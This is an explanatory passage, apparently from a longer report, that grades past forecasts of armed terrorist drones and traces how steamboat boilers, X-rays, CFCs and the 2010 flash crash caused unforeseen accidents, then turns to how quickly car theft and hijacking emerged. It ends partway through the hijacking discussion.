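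But better foresight might not have changed much, because nobody was responsible for the network as a whole. Each site looked after its own computers, and the companies that sold them were slow to repair flaws. Bradner cites a report that the two flawed programs had been known to be unsafe for years. Morris had reported a different Unix flaw five years earlier, and it had still not been fixed. Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, wrote five days after the outbreak that "something like it was inevitable", and that reporting security problems did not get them fixed. More than a month after the outbreak, several manufacturers had reportedly still not sent their customers a repair for the two flaws.

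## How well did the warnings about armed drones match what happened?

Armed drones are a better test of forecasts than the Internet worm of 1988, because few of the people who ran the Internet then had imagined a worm, so there were hardly any forecasts to check. More than ten years before the first known killing by a militant group's drone, specialists were warning that terrorists would arm drones, which are aircraft with no pilot on board. They described the attackers, weapons and targets they had in mind, so we can compare each of these with what happened.

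### Early plots, real and doubtful

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, was the first terrorist group known to have taken an interest in drones. In 1993 or 1994 it bought two remote-controlled helicopters for the equivalent of $36,000. *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016), a study of terrorists' use of drones, reports that the cult considered using them to assassinate a rival religious leader by spreading the nerve gas sarin. Members crashed one helicopter into a tree and the other into the ground. In 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway without using any aircraft, killing fourteen people, one of whom died 25 years later.

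In *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*, Scheu and Bleek reviewed dozens of works that mention the cult's helicopters and found that nearly all the information comes from one book. Two official documents also mention the helicopters but add nothing. About two-thirds of the other works relied on a source that cited none of these three. The cult did buy the helicopters, but it's unclear how seriously it considered using them for a gas attack.

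The evidence about al-Qaeda is worse. Press reports described plots to attack the leaders of the G8 countries in Genoa in 2001, to release anthrax from a drone, and to bring down airliners. Rassler left all three out of his study because they were disproven or poorly supported. Three months later, *Entering the Era of ‘Unmanned Terrorism’* (Romaniuk and Burgers, 2017) still presented them as fact. Only one of the 13 one-off cases that Rassler accepted had proven ties to al-Qaeda. In that case, an American who had trained with the group looked into remote-controlled boats and a helicopter in 2006, but apparently got no further.

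The evidence about other groups is firmer. In August 2002, Colombian soldiers raided a camp of the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army, and found nine model aeroplanes that the rebels reportedly meant to fill with explosives. That December, an agent for the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba bought an autopilot for model aircraft from an American company, and he later asked for advice on a hobbyists' web forum.

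### What the forecasters expected

In *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons* (about 2005), Gormley considered how a group such as al-Qaeda might attack an American city from the air without a pilot. It might alter an old anti-ship missile and fire it from a freighter off the coast, but Gormley thought a small group couldn't do this without a state's help. He worried more about light planes that hobbyists build from kits. Without a pilot, such a plane could carry more explosives, or it could spread a chemical or biological agent.

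Gormley estimated that converting a plane would take at least two years of determined work and some outside help. He called the threat "low-probability, but high-consequence", and added that technical progress could change that assessment. He thought that model aircraft, which are easier to hide, carried too little to be as dangerous.

Miasnikov (2004), in *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, took small aircraft more seriously. His arms control centre near Moscow published the report in Russian in June 2004 and in English in March 2005. He knew of no terrorist drone attack at the time, but he concluded that the threat existed and would grow, and that it might be greater in Russia than in the United States. He argued that even a few kilograms of cargo could do substantial damage. Like Gormley, he feared chemical and biological attacks on cities. He also listed alleged cases,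 and several later studies built on his list.

Four years later, in July 2008, a regional branch of Russia's interior ministry cited the report as its reason for ordering officers to work with model aircraft clubs and look for members who might be planning attacks. Miasnikov hadn't expected his report to have this effect. He learned of the order only because hobbyists posted a copy online, and he never found out whether it did any good.

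Miasnikov (2011) returned to the subject in a talk to military lawyers, *The Threat of the Use of Small UAVs by Terrorists*. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) He now thought model aircraft were the most worrying kind of drone, because anyone could legally buy, build and test them. He expected terrorists to target crowds, and cited a simulation in which an anthrax attack on a large American city killed 123,000 people. But he also said it would be a mistake to "overplay the threat", because the few attempts so far had all failed.

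In 2008, Brian Jackson and other researchers at RAND, an American think tank, were less worried. They compared drones with guns and ordinary bombs as ways of attacking the United States and found no major advantage for drones in most cases. As Rassler recounts, they called drones a "niche threat" that terrorists would use now and then but that would not replace simpler methods.

Experts at a war game in Washington in October 2015 made the forecast closest to the event. According to Discover's *Islamic State Video Shows Weaponized Drones at War*, they predicted that groups such as Islamic State could arm small commercial drones, attack civilian and military targets from a distance, and film the results for propaganda.

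### Eighteen years of attacks

The most useful public count of armed drone attacks by non-state groups is in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024), which lists 1,122 attacks from 2006 to 2023. Håvard Haugstvedt, a researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, collected them from news alerts, weekly searches, the Global Terrorism Database, an online conflict map and another analyst's list of Islamic State attacks. He later added incidents reported on social media.

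The earliest attack on the list dates from 2006, when the Lebanese group Hezbollah launched three armed drones at Israel and Israeli fighter jets intercepted all of them. The next attack came eight years later, when Hezbollah targeted a rival group in Syria. The number of attacks then rose to a peak in 2017, fell, and reached a new high in 2023. The Middle East and North Africa account for 91.3% of the attacks. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, carried out 431 attacks and Islamic State 257.

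These figures are probably too low. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, reports that the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 aerial bombings a month around the spring of 2017. At that rate, it would have passed Haugstvedt's total of 257 Islamic State attacks for the entire period in less than five months. In June 2017, a Syrian fighter near Raqqa told French journalists that drones bombed his unit 15 or 16 times a day. Few of those bombings would have been reported individually in the news.

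Haugstvedt counts 494 deaths and 868 injuries. He knew the death toll for 623 attacks, which averaged 0.79 deaths each, but two of them raise that average considerably. A Houthi attack on a military camp in Yemen in January 2020 killed 111 people, and an attack on a military college in the Syrian city of Homs in October 2023 killed at least 89. The attackers also used missiles in both cases, so drones did not cause all of these deaths. The other 621 attacks killed at most 294 people in total, so more than half of them must have killed nobody.

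About half of all the attacks reached their target, and defenders stopped 37.3%. In the 2020 version of the dataset, the share stopped was only 21%, so defenders seem to have improved, although Haugstvedt also reassessed some of the older cases.

### Why the attacks multiplied

The jump in 2017 had a lot to do with the arrival of cheap drones that were easy to fly. Hobbyists had been flying radio-controlled planes for decades, but it took practice, as Aum's members discovered. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small drone with four rotors (a quadcopter) and a stabilised camera. It could hover by itself, even in wind, so a beginner could fly it almost at once. It cost $629, so Aum could have bought 57 of them for the price of its two helicopters, ignoring inflation.

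Islamic State acquired quadcopters and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, according to Rassler, and added simple, cheap devices for dropping small bombs. In January 2017 it released a video showing nearly a dozen such attacks. The American general Raymond Thomas recalled a day early that year when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi army's advance nearly stopped. The troops had only small arms to shoot at them. The campaign shrank as the group lost territory, and only seven sightings were reported in September 2017.

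The group's first known killing with a drone involved a model plane with a foam body, not a quadcopter. Al Arabiya's *ISIS drone kills Kurdish fighters, hurts French troops* (2016) reports that the plane came down in northern Iraq on 2 October 2016 and that Kurdish fighters took it back to their camp to examine it, where a hidden bomb exploded, killing two of them and injuring two French soldiers. Somebody could have done the same with a model plane in the 1990s. The quadcopter made it possible to repeat attacks dozens of times a month, but it doesn't explain why the first killing happened when it did.

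The quadcopter also doesn't explain most of the attacks since then. Groups with ties to Iran, including the Houthis, Hezbollah and Hamas, account for 53.9% of Haugstvedt's total. Some of them use commercial drones too, but Iran has also given them designs, parts and training for much larger aircraft. Some Houthi drones can fly more than a thousand kilometres, which a shop-bought quadcopter can't. These groups had the outside help that Gormley thought terrorists would need.

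### From Ukraine to 2026

Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have used drones on a far larger scale than any militant group. From September 2024 to February 2025, Russia launched more than 1,000 long-range attack drones a month, which is about the number of attacks in Haugstvedt's entire 18-year record. Both armies also fly huge numbers of small drones built from commercial parts.

Paterson and Khalil (2026) argue in *The ungoverned sky* that the war has shown extremists elsewhere how much they can do with widely available parts and software. They don't expect domestic extremists to match an army, but they find that the number of violent plots involving drones has risen sharply in five years. In 2024, American authorities stopped plots against a Pride parade in Phoenix and a power station in Nashville. Belgian authorities foiled a plot against politicians in October 2025, and a month later Australian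 police arrested seven people who had explosives and a drone with a bomb attached.

Skills can also pass directly from armies to armed groups. In late 2024, news reports said that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian rebel group. That December, the group overthrew Bashar al-Assad's Russian-backed government.

Drug cartels in Mexico have also used armed drones against each other and against soldiers and police. Haugstvedt could verify only 22 such attacks up to 2023. Mexican officials have reported far more, but without the dates, places and targets he needed to include them. Any base rate for cartel drone attacks must therefore rely on a count that is either too low or hard to check.

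Attack counts such as those from Haugstvedt's list also leave out groups that never use drones, so they can only show how often known users attacked. Swed (2019), in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology*, points out that nobody knows under what conditions armed groups do or don't take up drones. He and Kerry Chávez have since built a dataset, dated 2026, on how such groups adopt new technology. A forecaster could use data of this kind to estimate how likely a given group is to start using drones.

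### Grading the forecasts

The forecasters were right about the type of harm. Non-state groups did arm cheap aircraft, and air defences built for larger targets struggled to stop them. Miasnikov predicted the type of aircraft better than Gormley, since small drones mattered far more than converted kit planes. Gormley was right that small drones carry little, but he underestimated how much a group could achieve by sending many of them.

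The warnings were less accurate about who would attack, and where. Gormley had al-Qaeda and American cities in mind, and Miasnikov worried about crowds, especially in Russia. But most attacks took place in or around Middle Eastern wars, and half of them were aimed at military targets, or two-thirds if we leave out attacks whose target is unknown. The Houthis are a partial exception, because they have also attacked airports, oil facilities and merchant ships.

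RAND's description of armed drones as a "niche threat" was a poor fit for Iraq and Syria in 2017, but it has held up well so far outside war zones. Attackers tried and failed to kill Venezuela's president with drones in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021. In the United States, a man dropped home-made bombs from a drone on his ex-girlfriend's house in 2019. But such cases remain rare, and the plots that police have stopped show more interest in using armed drones than ability to do so.

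On timing, the warnings were early. The table counts from June 2004, when Miasnikov's report came out in Russian.

| Event | Date | Time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah flies a drone over Israel | November 2004 | 5 months |
| First recorded attack, by Hezbollah | 2006 | 2 years |
| Second recorded attack, also by Hezbollah | 2014 | 10 years |
| First known killing by Islamic State | October 2016 | 12 years |
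| First peak in attacks | 2017 | 13 years |
| Highest annual total up to 2023 | 2023 | 19 years |

The first of these events, Hezbollah's flight of a drone over Israel for nearly half an hour, must have looked like quick confirmation of the warnings. *Terrorists Develop Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004), a comment from Miasnikov's own Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, appeared a month later. Almost nothing followed for a decade, apart from three drones that Israel shot down. A government that bought defences against small drones in 2005 might well have scrapped them before it needed them.

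The early warnings gave no dates, though, so it is hard to call their timing wrong. A prediction that a threat "will grow" is wrong only if the threat never grows. The 2015 war game came much closer, missing the first killing by only a year. But by then Hezbollah had already attacked with drones in Syria, and Islamic State had been using them to scout targets since 2014, so the experts had much less to guess.

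Forecasters most feared that drones would be used for mass killing with chemical or biological weapons, and they have been largely wrong about this. Haugstvedt describes no such attack. He finds that even drone attacks with ordinary explosives have rarely caused mass casualties, and he concludes that the groups are not actively trying to cause them. His conclusion about intent is less certain than his finding about casualties, since a group may aim at soldiers simply because it is fighting a war against them.

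### Is the worst case only delayed?

One reply is that the forecasters may still turn out to be right. In 2011, seven years after his report, Miasnikov said that no attempt had succeeded. Anyone judging the warnings that year would have dismissed even the ones about ordinary explosives, and would have been proved wrong by 2017.

We also can't infer much about the risk of a rare event from its absence so far. If the chance of a mass-casualty drone attack with a chemical or biological weapon had been 2% a year, there would have been a 67% chance of twenty years without one. At 10% a year, that chance would have been only 12%. The record is therefore evidence against the view that such an attack was likely soon, but hardly any evidence against Gormley, who called it improbable. We also can't rule out that governments prevented some attacks, in which case the fear was not simply a false alarm.

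But the reply is weaker than it looks, because explosive attacks faced a different obstacle from chemical and biological ones. Militants already had explosives but lacked an easy way to fly them to a target. Quadcopters gave them one, and attacks followed within a few years. Gormley thought that reliable flight would be the hardest part of converting a plane, and in small drones it is now cheap and ordinary. If flight had also been the main obstacle to chemical and biological attacks, some group would probably have attempted one by now.

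Making or obtaining the agent is probably harder than delivering it, and a better drone doesn't help with that. Aum had a large chemical weapons programme, produced sarin, and attacked the subway without its helicopters. According to Scheu and Bleek, the cult bungled its biological weapons programme so badly that it harmed nobody. The danger could still grow if such weapons became easier to make, but the spread of drones since 2013 is weak evidence that this is about to happen.

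## How have technologies caused new accidents that nobody intended?

Nobody intends an accident, so a forecaster can't start from anyone's aims, as they could with militants who arm a drone. The people closest to a new machine also often believe it is safe. Steamboats, X-ray tubes, refrigerators and electronic stock markets all led to accidents that could not have happened before, though people could see the danger much earlier in some cases than in others.

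### Exploding boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries had high-pressure engines and a row of long iron boilers. Hot gas from the fire passed through tubes inside each boiler, and the water around them kept the metal from overheating. The water pumps ran off the main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, but crews kept the fires going at the dock to save time. As the water boiled away, the uncovered metal grew hot and weak, and the boiler could burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks.

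Everyone knew that boilers could explode. Langlois and colleagues cite an estimate that explosions killed 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848, or about 100 a year. Crews also knew that low water in the boiler was dangerous, but not why. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded.

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to find the cause. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers ran experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the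 rivers knew of it. The findings did not circulate widely until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

States had tried to regulate the boats earlier. Alabama required inspections from 1826, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls such laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within one state. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), Congress hesitated because owners objected, experts disagreed about the causes, and many members doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property. A bill of 1832 would have dealt with the lack of boiler water at the dock, but it failed.

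In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed a law within three months. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months but set no standard for the inspections. The owner paid the inspector five dollars per visit. The act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever they stopped. This lowered the pressure, but the escaping steam used up the boiler's water, and the act did not require a pump that could replace it while the boat was stopped.

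The U.S. Congress corrected much of this in August 1852. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. A boiler that fails this test splits or leaks but does not explode, because water hardly expands when the pressure drops. The law also required boats to have a reliable water supply "whether such vessel is in motion or not".

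Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates and distances for the western rivers, which readers can use to calculate the totals before and after the second law.

| Period | Person-miles travelled | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1837–1844 | 6.0 billion | 74 | 777 | 130 |
| 1845–1852 | 12.0 billion | 103 | 1,191 | 99 |
| 1853–1860 | 20.8 billion | 47 | 578 | 28 |

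The number of deaths halved after 1852 even though people travelled much more. After Langlois and colleagues adjusted for the existing trend, the 1852 law was still associated with about 65% fewer explosions per mile, while the 1838 law had no detectable effect. Some of the improvement probably came from a new pump, the "doctor", which kept working while a boat was docked. It came into wide use just before 1852, as did glass gauges that showed the water level.

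The risk of a steamboat explosion per mile travelled was already falling before the effective law. Explosions on the western rivers rose from 4 in 1825 to 16 in 1850, but travel grew 32-fold, so the risk per mile fell by seven-eighths. Newspaper readers saw the explosions but not the growth in travel, so the danger could seem out of control. Some quoted death tolls are also doubtful. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the act. But the western rivers had only 238 such deaths in the whole of 1852, so the larger figure probably includes fires and collisions.

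Congress therefore had plenty of past cases to learn from. By 1832 some members also had roughly the right remedy, but Congress took another twenty years to make it law.

### X-rays and the long wait for cancer

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and hundreds of people were soon experimenting with them. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) describes how quickly the injuries began. Within three months a man had lost a patch of hair after trying to detect a coin through his head. A month later Thomas Edison complained of sore, red eyes. That summer a student named Herbert Hawks demonstrated an X-ray machine in a New York department store for two to three hours a day. After four days he had to stop, and two weeks later the skin came off his hands.

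The cause of his injury was less obvious. The rays caused no pain at the time, and the burn appeared only later. A dentist at a meeting recorded in *The New York Institute of Stomatology* put the delay at about nine days and admitted he had no idea why it happened. Some experimenters blamed electric charges around the tube, and others blamed ultraviolet light, ozone or particles of platinum.

In February 1898 Stover, a Denver doctor, told colleagues in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* that good X-ray equipment in competent hands could not burn anyone. As proof, he said he had stood with his chest a couple of inches from the tube about thirty times, for fifteen minutes each time, and felt no ill effects. In May of that year, Rollins went further in *Burning by Röntgen Rays*, writing that if any fact about the rays was well established, "it is that it cannot burn".

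Rollins relied on an experiment in which he had burned his hand with a tube that gave off no X-rays. This showed that electricity could cause burns, but not that X-rays couldn't. He also relied on a claim by the inventor Nikola Tesla that an earthed sheet of aluminium prevented burns by carrying off the charge. But aluminium also absorbs the weaker X-rays, which do much of the damage to skin, so a successful test of the screen would have seemed to confirm the wrong theory. Experiments on rats in 1900 convinced most researchers that X-rays caused the burns, and Rollins confirmed the result in 1901.

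By then cancers were appearing on hands that the rays had already damaged. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) dates the first death to 1900. Clarence Dally, a glassblower in Edison's laboratory, died in October 1904 after surgeons had amputated both his arms. Kemerink and colleagues collected records of 412 deaths among people who worked with X-rays or radium, mostly from a German memorial book. Among those who died of skin cancer caused by X-rays, half had started working with the rays at least 17 years before they were diagnosed or lost a finger, and at least 31 years before they died.

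An observer at the time would have guessed a much shorter delay. In 1911 a German doctor named Hesse studied the known cases and found that death came after nine and a half years on average. But X-rays were only 15 years old, so nobody could yet have died 30 years after starting to work with them. Any early estimate of a long delay will be too short for the same reason, because the slowest cases haven't appeared yet.

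Kemerink and colleagues also estimated the risk to people starting to work with X-rays. To do this they needed the total number of users, so they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish. If a quarter of the known future victims working in Germany in a given year were on the German X-ray society's membership list, the list probably covered about a quarter of all users. They estimated that between 10% and 25% of those who began in 1896 eventually died from radiation. The risk was 1–2% for people who began between 1900 and 1908, and close to zero by 1935. The 1896 figure is uncertain, as they admit, but the fall in risk is too large to be an artefact.

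The deaths were therefore a misleading measure of how dangerous the work was at the time. It was most dangerous in 1896, before anyone had died from it. By the 1920s a beginner faced a much smaller risk, even though many of the early workers were dying.

Herzig (2001), a historian, argues in *In the Name of Science* that ignorance does not explain the deaths of early X-ray workers. Leading journals had reported serious burns by the end of 1896, and some workers carried on for years after their first amputation. Mihran Kassabian of Philadelphia published a warning about the rays, but kept using them and died at 42. His obituary, *Dr. Mihran K. Kassabian* (1910), calls his life "a sacrifice on the altar of science". In Herzig's view, the young profession built its identity partly on such sacrifices.

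Her argument works better for the later years than for the first ones. The warnings of 1896 were about burns, and a person might accept the risk of a burn but not of a fatal cancer, which nobody had yet seen X-rays cause. Kemerink and colleagues add that early exposure had already determined many workers' fate, so stopping later did them little good. Some operators were also misinformed. Eller, a dentist, recalls in *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator* (1920) repeated assurances that he needed no lead screen beyond the bowl around the tube. His fingers broke out in a rash in 1918, more than twenty years after the first reports.

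The skin cancers grew on visibly damaged hands, but leukaemia had no such visible link to its cause, and doctors argued for decades about whether radiation could produce it. In 1944, nearly half a century after Röntgen discovered X-rays, a researcher named March compared death notices and found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of 173 deaths among American radiologists, against 0.44% among other doctors. The tenfold difference rested on about eight leukaemia deaths among the radiologists.

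### A gas that was safe in the kitchen

Unlike X-ray workers, who could watch their own hands for injuries, the chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had no similar way to notice harm. Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all poisonous, and leaks killed people at home. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for a non-toxic, non-flammable gas and found one in 1928 among compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

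CFCs passed these tests because they hardly react with anything, which is also why they last so long in the air. Rain does not wash them out, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Manufacturers later also put them in spray cans and foam, and most of the CFCs they made eventually escaped.

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of these gases over the Atlantic with a very sensitive detector he had invented, and found it all the way to Antarctica. He and his co-authors wrote in *Nature* in 1973 that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". They were indeed far too dilute to poison anyone, at a few dozen parts per trillion.

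Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, asked what eventually happened to the gas. They published the answer in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs last for 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from much of that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

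ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. One atom can do this many thousands of times before another reaction binds it, so a trace of gas can thin the whole ozone layer.

Midgley probably could not have worked this out. The physicist Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer only in 1930, and scientists did not seriously consider until decades later that traces of other gases might destroy ozone in this way. More years of animal testing would not have helped, because the gas was harmless to breathe in small amounts.

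Molina and Rowland's 1974 theory implied that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone gradually, mostly high in the stratosphere. It did not predict the worst loss, which British scientists reported in 1985. Springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Scientists later traced this loss to chlorine reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which the models had left out. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production.

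Extra ultraviolet light causes more skin cancers and cataracts, but people also get both without it, so nobody can compile a casualty list like those for boilers and X-rays. Midgley's gas probably also saved some lives by replacing poisonous gases.

### Thirty-six minutes on the stock market

The accident of 6 May 2010 lasted well under an hour. Staff at the two American market regulators released their findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote those findings at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own study of the trading records.

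At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The investor used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The investor had made a similar sale earlier with methods that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

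The 9% rule was meant to keep the sale small relative to the market. That works if volume shows how many people want to buy. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose software resells contracts very soon after buying them, often to other high-frequency traders. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

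The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. At 9% of trading volume, that implies a total of about 30,000 contracts a minute. Suppose the fast traders then pass the same contracts around until volume doubles. To keep its share at 9%, the program sells 5,400 contracts in the next minute, although no new buyer has arrived.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' description of a "hot potato" effect among high-frequency traders just after 2:45. In 14 seconds they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28 offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

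The fall had already spread to individual shares because traders who profit from small price gaps had been buying E-minis and selling shares. Falling prices also set off customers' standing orders to sell. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) calls the crash the largest one-day drop on record, but that is true only of the points the Dow Jones index lost at its lowest moment, and the 1987 crash was far larger in percentage terms.

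Most of the programs did what their owners had designed them to do. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. That would hardly have mattered on a quiet day, but worrying news from Europe had already made buyers scarce. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

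One person did intend some harm. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with trying to mislead other traders, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders probably added to the pressure on prices, but he was trying to profit from small movements, and there is no sign that he wanted a crash.

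### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow had described this kind of accident 25 years earlier. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and may not be able to see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, not because they are common.

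Extra safeguards may not solve the problem, because they are also parts that can interact. Engineers often estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying the chances that each part will fail. If two valves each fail independently once in a thousand uses, both will fail together once in a million. But if a single power cut disables both, the chance could be closer to one in a thousand. Perrow also argued that it is hard for one organisation to manage a system that is both tightly coupled and complex, because tight coupling requires strict central rules while complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise.

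Of the four accidents in this section, only the flash crash fits Perrow's theory well. A steamboat boiler burst because one part overheated, X-rays hurt people directly, and CFCs took decades to do their damage. So even completely solving the problem he described would have prevented only one of the four.

The main reply came from researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have few serious accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises what these organisations have in common. Staff treat small irregularities as warnings, and managers value maintenance as much as novelty. Several people check the same thing independently. After a failure, investigators try to improve the system before they look for someone to punish.

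This research shows that careful organisations can run dangerous systems for a long time, but it does not quite refute Perrow. As with chemical attacks by drone, twenty years without a rare disaster may partly be luck. The researchers also chose organisations that were already safe and had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell which habits kept those organisations safe.

The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, shows how such habits can fail. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rocket's rubber seals leak. But earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, and managers had come to accept the damage as normal, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan named "normalization of deviance". Kroll and colleagues conclude that letting people object is not enough unless somebody has agreed in advance that certain objections will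 stop the launch.

That advice assumes somebody is in charge, but nobody ran the market in May 2010, when thousands of firms were trading with each other across several exchanges, or the whole Internet when the Morris worm spread in 1988. The five-second pause in trading helped in 2010 by giving buyers time to return. It loosened the coupling, as Perrow's theory would suggest, and it didn't require anyone to understand the crash while it was happening. The pump that worked at the dock was a similar improvement, because it removed a danger that crews had been forced to manage by being careful.

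Kroll and colleagues draw on this work to give advice on AI. They argue that a model's score on a safety test describes one component and is a poor guide to what will happen once a company connects the model to other software and hurried staff use it. They also object when a company makes a person responsible for catching the machine's mistakes without giving that person the means to do so. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, though the car's software had also failed to recognise her.

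They are less convincing when they generalise that the causes of catastrophes such as Chernobyl and *Challenger* "were well-known beforehand but not acted upon", and conclude that AI does not need a new science of safety. Investigators search for ignored warnings after a disaster but rarely after a successful launch, so nobody knows how many similar warnings turned out to be wrong. CFCs are also a counterexample, since General Motors had no warning about the ozone layer. A better safety culture might have helped the passengers on the *Moselle*, but it would not have led Midgley to investigate what CFCs did in the stratosphere.

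## How quickly do new harms appear after a technology arrives?

X-rays were injuring people within months of their discovery, but factories had been making CFCs for more than fifty years before scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica. Most new harms fall between these extremes. Car theft, aircraft hijacking and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files or device until the victim pays) help explain the differences, because all three first happened long before they became common.

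### Car theft

Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886. The first known car theft came ten years later, in June 1896, when a mechanic in Paris stole his employer Baron de Zuylen's Peugeot, according to Grace's Guide's *Baron de Zuylen*. The historian John Heitmann dates the first theft reported in an American motoring magazine to autumn 1902 in Automobile and American Life's *Automobile Theft before WWI* (2014). Los Angeles had its first car theft on 16 November 1904, according to Automotive History's *The history of auto theft in Los Angeles begins*.

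Early cars were easy to steal. The driver of a French De Dion-Bouton could remove a small plug from the ignition, but a plug from any other De Dion-Bouton would work in its place. Heitmann suggests that hardly anyone worried about this, because car owners were rich and had no obvious reason to steal each other's cars. Owners were more suspicious of chauffeurs and garage owners.

Car theft became a serious problem in the 1910s. Eleven insurance companies set up a bureau in 1912 to circulate descriptions of stolen cars, and in 1914 a New York prosecutor charged a New Jersey garage owner who ran the first known ring of car thieves. Congress made it a federal crime to move stolen cars between states in 1919. *Automobile Theft and the 1920s City Scene* (Automobile and American Life, 2024) reports more than 2,600 thefts in Chicago alone in 1918, and an estimated 200,000 to 250,000 a year across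 the United States by 1925.

### Hijacking

On 21 February 1931, armed revolutionaries surrounded an aircraft that had just landed at Arequipa in Peru and told the pilot to fly them elsewhere, but he refused. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the stand-off lasted ten days, until the soldiers announced that their revolution had succeeded and let him go in return for flying one of them to Lima.

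This is the earliest of 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003 that Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) compiled from official and academic records in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*. The next one on their list dates from 1947, but they missed at least two in between. Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Pan Am's First Hijacking* describes one from September 1932, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Murderous Story of America's First Hijacking* describes another from 1939, in which Earnest Pletch killed his flying instructor, Carl Bivens.

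Even so, hijackings were rare for more than thirty years. The annual worldwide total first passed ten in 1968, when there were 20 in the United States and 15 elsewhere. Hijackings peaked at 39 in the United States in 1969 and at 64 elsewhere in 1970. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes counts only airliner hijackings and finds eight American cases from 1961 to 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, and one in 1973.

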